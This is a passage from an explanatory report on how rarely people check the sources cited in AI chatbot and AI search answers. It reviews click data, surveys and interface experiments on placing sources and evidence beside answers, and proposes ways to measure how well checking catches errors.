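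The records contain the messages and some stored source data, but they don't show whether people clicked on links or what else they did in their browsers. If someone opened three links, found that they supported the answer and moved on to another question, the analysis counts that person as having accepted the answer without visible checking. Many of the links users saw are probably missing too. Perplexity builds its answers from web pages, yet only 0.5% of its answers in the records contain a written web address, compared with 2.5% in the collection of only ChatGPT conversations.

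The Pew Research Center (2025) measured clicks using browsing data from 900 US adults who had agreed to share it. They made nearly 69,000 Google searches in March 2025, according to The Decoder's *Pew finds that only 1 percent of users click a source link*. When an AI summary appeared above the results, people clicked a source inside the summary in 1% of visits, as Slashdot's *Google Users Are Less Likely To Click on Links* reports. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits without a summary.

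The summaries may not account for all of that difference, because Google shows them more often for some kinds of question than others. Many searches also need no checking, and an ordinary result can serve as a check too. Still, 1% is very low. In the earlier invented example, where 8% of answers were wrong, readers had to catch more than one in six errors before citations reduced harm. If people opened a source for only 1% of answers, they would check at most one wrong answer in eight, which is too few, even if every click fell on a wrong answer.

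### What people say they do

People report checking sources far more often than this. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and news report 2025* (2025) surveyed people in six countries. One-third of those who see AI answers in search said they consistently click through to the sources, and 28% said they rarely or never do.

A British survey reported in July 2026 gives similar figures. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media site in a response. The figure was 34% for a Google search with an AI Overview and 37% for AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. The polling firm Ipsos questioned 1,000 people for the AOP, the trade body for Britain's online publishers, whose members earn money from visits to their sites. Because the AOP has an interest in showing that AI keeps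 readers away, one might suspect that the figures are too low, but they are many times higher than the rate Pew recorded.

The surveys count people and Pew counted visits, so the figures aren't directly comparable. But if a third of people clicked a source in just one AI summary out of ten, nobody else ever clicked, and everyone searched equally often, sources would get clicks in more than 3% of visits, three times what Pew found. People probably remember the times they clicked, or describe what they think they should do. The London students who used Copilot showed a similar gap between plans and behavior.

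### What a check costs

A reader who wants to check a claim has to find the relevant passage, read it and judge whether it supports the claim. An ordinary citation helps with only part of the first step, because it leads to a whole document, perhaps a 40-page guideline. The number after the sentence also gives no hint of what the document contains. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes such citations as having little "scent." The term comes from a theory that compares people looking for information to animals looking for food, which follow a trail only if it seems worth the effort.

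On this view, checking a claim makes sense when

chance the claim is wrong × chance the check reveals it × cost of acting on the error > cost of the check

Suppose a check takes two minutes, the reader thinks there is a 5% chance that the claim is wrong, and a check would reveal half of such errors. The check would then catch an error one time in 40, so it is worthwhile only if acting on the error would waste more than 80 minutes of the reader's time. For most trivia it wouldn't, so not checking is sensible. If a better design cut the check to 30 seconds, the threshold would fall to 20 minutes.

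People don't do this calculation, but it explains why they check less as they come to trust a system. A reader who thinks the chance of error is only 1% should do the two-minute check only when an error would lose them more than 400 minutes. As chatbots improve, checks will therefore need to become quicker just to keep people checking as often as they do now.

### Bringing the source closer

The simplest way to make checking easier is to put the evidence on the same screen as the answer. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did this with 208 people, separate from the screenshot experiment by Warren, Eser and colleagues. Each participant saw eight claims, such as the claim that a windmill never generates as much energy as it took to build. An AI system judged each claim true or false and gave its certainty as a percentage. Participants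 could open two boxes on the page to see the documents the AI had used. They had five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim, and only three never opened any. Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, and participants used 35.7% of those, compared with 73.4% of the correct ones. Participants who trusted the AI more were less likely to say they had based their decisions on the evidence, as we would expect if people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

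The convenience of the boxes may not fully explain the large difference from earlier click rates, because evaluating the AI was the participants' whole task and there was little else to do on the page. Everyone had access to the documents, so the experiment can't show how many wrong verdicts people would have used without them. Participants could also easily avoid deciding by choosing "more research", which they did for more than a quarter of the correct verdicts.

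Some participants also saw an AI-written explanation that referred to the documents. Of these, 55% to 57% opened every document, compared with 83% of those who saw no explanation, but they didn't use significantly more wrong verdicts. A short account of the evidence may sometimes be enough. The researchers had removed the names of the sources, and some participants took statistics as a sign of quality, which is a poor substitute for knowing who wrote the page.

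Two experiments tested where on the screen the sources should go. In both, people researched a disputed policy question, such as whether the US government should provide universal health care, and wrote a short essay with help from a chatbot that searched the web. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) compared four placements with a version that showed no sources, using 394 people. *Seeing to Think?* (He and Liu, 2026) tested the same four placements with 372 people and required each essay to cite at least four sources.

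These are averages per person from the 2026 experiment. A card shows a source's title, website and a snippet of text.

| Where the sources appeared | Hovers over source cards | Sources opened | Time spent reading them |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a closed list above the answer | 5 | 4.5 | 69 seconds |
| On a card that pops up over the citation | 6 | 1.2 | 23 seconds |
| In an open list below the answer | 26 | 2.2 | 41 seconds |
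| In a sidebar, level with each citation | 33 | 2.6 | 52 seconds |

People hovered far more over visible cards, though some of this was surely accidental because the cards took up so much of the screen. The visible cards didn't lead to more reading. People opened the most sources when the closed list hid the details, probably because they couldn't preview the sources any other way. Similarly, people in the 2025 experiment averaged 0.85 clicks with the closed list and 0.32 with the pop-up cards.

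With the pop-up cards, participants' essays contained an average of 5.4 citations, but participants had opened an average of only 1.2 sources. Most of them must have cited pages after seeing only a title and a snippet. Lawyers who do this can end up citing a real case that doesn't support their claim. Previews make checking easier, but people can also rely on them instead of reading the source.

Sources in the sidebar seem to have helped people think, but only when there were many. In 2026, He and Liu used a language model to score the essays for skills such as combining several sources and relying on facts. With few citations, the sidebar group scored lower than the closed-list group. The gap narrowed as citations increased, and the published estimates suggest that the sidebar group pulled ahead at roughly 20 citations per conversation, below the average of about 26. The scores measure how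 well people argued, and neither experiment tested whether people noticed errors.

### Making support easier to judge

Kambhamettu and colleagues went further and replaced the single jump from a citation to a document with a series of smaller steps. Their system, which answers questions from scientific papers, works like this:

1. The reader clicks a sentence in the answer, and the system splits it into separate claims.
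2. For each claim, colored bars show how many passages in the cited papers support or contradict it.
3. Clicking a bar brings up the passages themselves.
4. Clicking a passage opens the paper at that point, with the words highlighted and a note on how they relate to the claim.
5. If the passage only cites an earlier study, the reader can often unfold that citation too and see what the earlier study found.

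Fifteen graduate and medical students each spent ten minutes reviewing the evidence for one claim with this system, and ten minutes reviewing the evidence for another with a chatbot that answers questions about papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory to reflect the evidence. A grader who didn't know which system they had used gave the rewritten claims an average score of 4.00 with this system and 2.87 with the chatbot. The students opened a passage in its original paper a median of 20 times, or about once every 30 seconds.

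This is strong evidence that better design can get people to read sources, at least when they are willing and able. Nearly all of the students had read more than 20 scientific papers, and reviewing the evidence was their assignment. The comparison was also demanding, because the chatbot contained the same papers and linked its answers to passages in them. One student said that with the chatbot, "the onus was on me to generate questions from the contradictory perspective."

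The system isn't ready for ordinary use, though. It was too slow to run live, so the researchers prepared the material in advance and looked up some of the papers by hand. It also searches only the papers the answer cites, so if the answer left out every opposing study, the bars would show solid support.

When a claim is about data, its source may be a calculation instead of a page, as in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots*. In one of its examples, a chatbot reports that 31.3% of South African mobile shoppers abandoned their carts. The citation opens a panel that a manager who can't read code can follow. It shows that the system selected those shoppers, found that 67.3% had put something in a cart and 36% had reached the checkout, and subtracted the second figure from the first.

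Each of the two experiments had 90 participants, who rated the accuracy of ten claims on a scale from −3 to +3. In the second experiment, four of the claims were wrong.

| What participants saw (second experiment) | Correct claims | Wrong claims |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The claim and the computer code | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The claim and the citation panel | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The drop for wrong claims is much larger than any that ordinary links achieved. But the panel was already open and marked each error in red, so participants only had to believe the warning rather than find the mistake themselves. The experiment is better evidence for displaying the result of an accurate automatic check than for relying on people to inspect a calculation.

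### Whether easier checking persuades more than it informs

Critics could object that designs that get people to look at sources may persuade them more than inform them. In He and Liu's 2025 experiment, only the sidebar placement significantly increased participants' agreement with the position they were researching, compared with seeing no sources. No placement significantly increased their satisfaction or how useful they found the answers. If sources that stay on screen can shift opinions even when people open few of them, a company or government could use the same design to make weak claims convincing.

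*New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) also supports the objection. It reports that more than 90% of people trusted an AI answer when they completely trusted the source it cited, compared with around 10% when they completely distrusted the source. AOP's summary adds that people are more likely to accept an answer without clicking when they trust the source. Citing a respected publisher can therefore lead readers to skip the check that the citation was meant to encourage, even though chatbots sometimes credit respected publishers with things they never reported.

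The experiments on data claims also show that evidence can persuade people who may not understand it. When all the claims were correct, adding computer code raised the average accuracy rating from 0.93 to 2.44, almost as much as the citation panel did. More than half of the people who saw the code had little or no programming experience.

The sidebar result is fragile, however. It was one of many comparisons and only just met the usual standard of statistical significance. The statistical model also let the effect vary with the number of citations, and the main estimate seems to apply to answers with hardly any citations. Taken literally, the model implies that most of the effect disappears at 26 citations, though that decline could be due to chance. In the 2026 experiment, where sources were placed had no significant effect on trust.

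More agreement isn't necessarily a harm either. Someone who reads good evidence for a policy and comes to support it has been persuaded and informed. An experiment has to include wrong answers to separate these effects, and the studies that did so are more reassuring. Participants who saw the evidence beside the AI's verdict used correct verdicts about twice as often as wrong ones. People who saw the code, even without any red marks, rated wrong claims lower than people who saw nothing did.

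In both of those experiments, people saw evidence that could reveal the error. If the evidence had been misleading, easier access to it would probably have misled them faster. Designers can reduce that risk by showing contradicting passages as prominently as supporting ones and by always naming the source.

### A reporter on deadline and a patient at home

Lack of time usually limits how much a professional can check. For example, a reporter might have 20 minutes to check 30 claims in a story. At the speeds that Irons and colleagues measured, she would need 23 minutes with full articles but only 16 and a half with just the relevant paragraphs, so she would finish in time only if she were taken to the right passages.

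For a reader who knows how to judge a source, an AI-written note on what a passage means is less useful than the surrounding text. Lawyers especially need that text, because the highlighted sentence in a court opinion may be one side's argument. But in a study by Kambhamettu and colleagues, only six of 15 students clearly looked at parts of a paper beyond the passage they had opened. Legal software could help by labeling the passage as argument, dissent or holding, provided the labels were accurate.

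A patient at home may have enough time to check a source, but judging it is the hard part. Warren and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment with health questions, people clicked sources only about 7% of the time, even though the stakes were potentially high. Perhaps many expected not to understand the page. If so, taking them to the relevant passage faster wouldn't help much.

It could even hurt. If the woman with kidney disease clicked the citation in her answer and saw a highlighted sentence about potassium salt preventing strokes, she would confirm the claim in seconds and still be in danger. She needed to see the sentence listing the patients the trial excluded. A tool that counts supporting and contradicting passages could miss that sentence, because excluding people with kidney disease doesn't contradict the finding. A system for patients should show in plain language who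 took part in a study next to what the study found, and suggest asking a pharmacist when the participants don't match the person asking.

### Data that would settle the matter

Companies that run chatbots are in the best position to measure how often people check sources, because they can record clicks on their own pages. The most useful figure would be how often people open a source when the answer is wrong, compared with when it is right. A low overall click rate would be much less worrying if most of the clicks were on sources for wrong answers. To measure this, experts would have to grade a sample of answers without knowing whether anyone had clicked, and record whether the cited page could have revealed the error.

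A company could then randomly assign consenting users to different displays, such as ordinary links, the supporting passage beside each claim, or passages for and against. If people catch 1% of wrong answers with ordinary links, researchers would need about 2,300 wrong answers per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 2%. If 5% of answers are wrong, that means about 46,000 answers per group. A popular chatbot could easily supply that many, but grading them would take a lot of work. Planting errors would reduce the grading, but a company can't ethically give real patients false medical advice.

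Clicks alone wouldn't show whether a check had worked, and they wouldn't capture errors that people caught by searching elsewhere. A newsroom could measure both by comparing the AI drafts its reporters received with the stories it published and counting how many errors remained under each display. A law firm could do the same with memos, and a hospital with notes, using staff who know they are in a study and a second reviewer to catch whatever they miss. Researchers would have to follow up with patients to ask what they did after reading the answer, then compare a sample of their accounts with pharmacy or clinic records.
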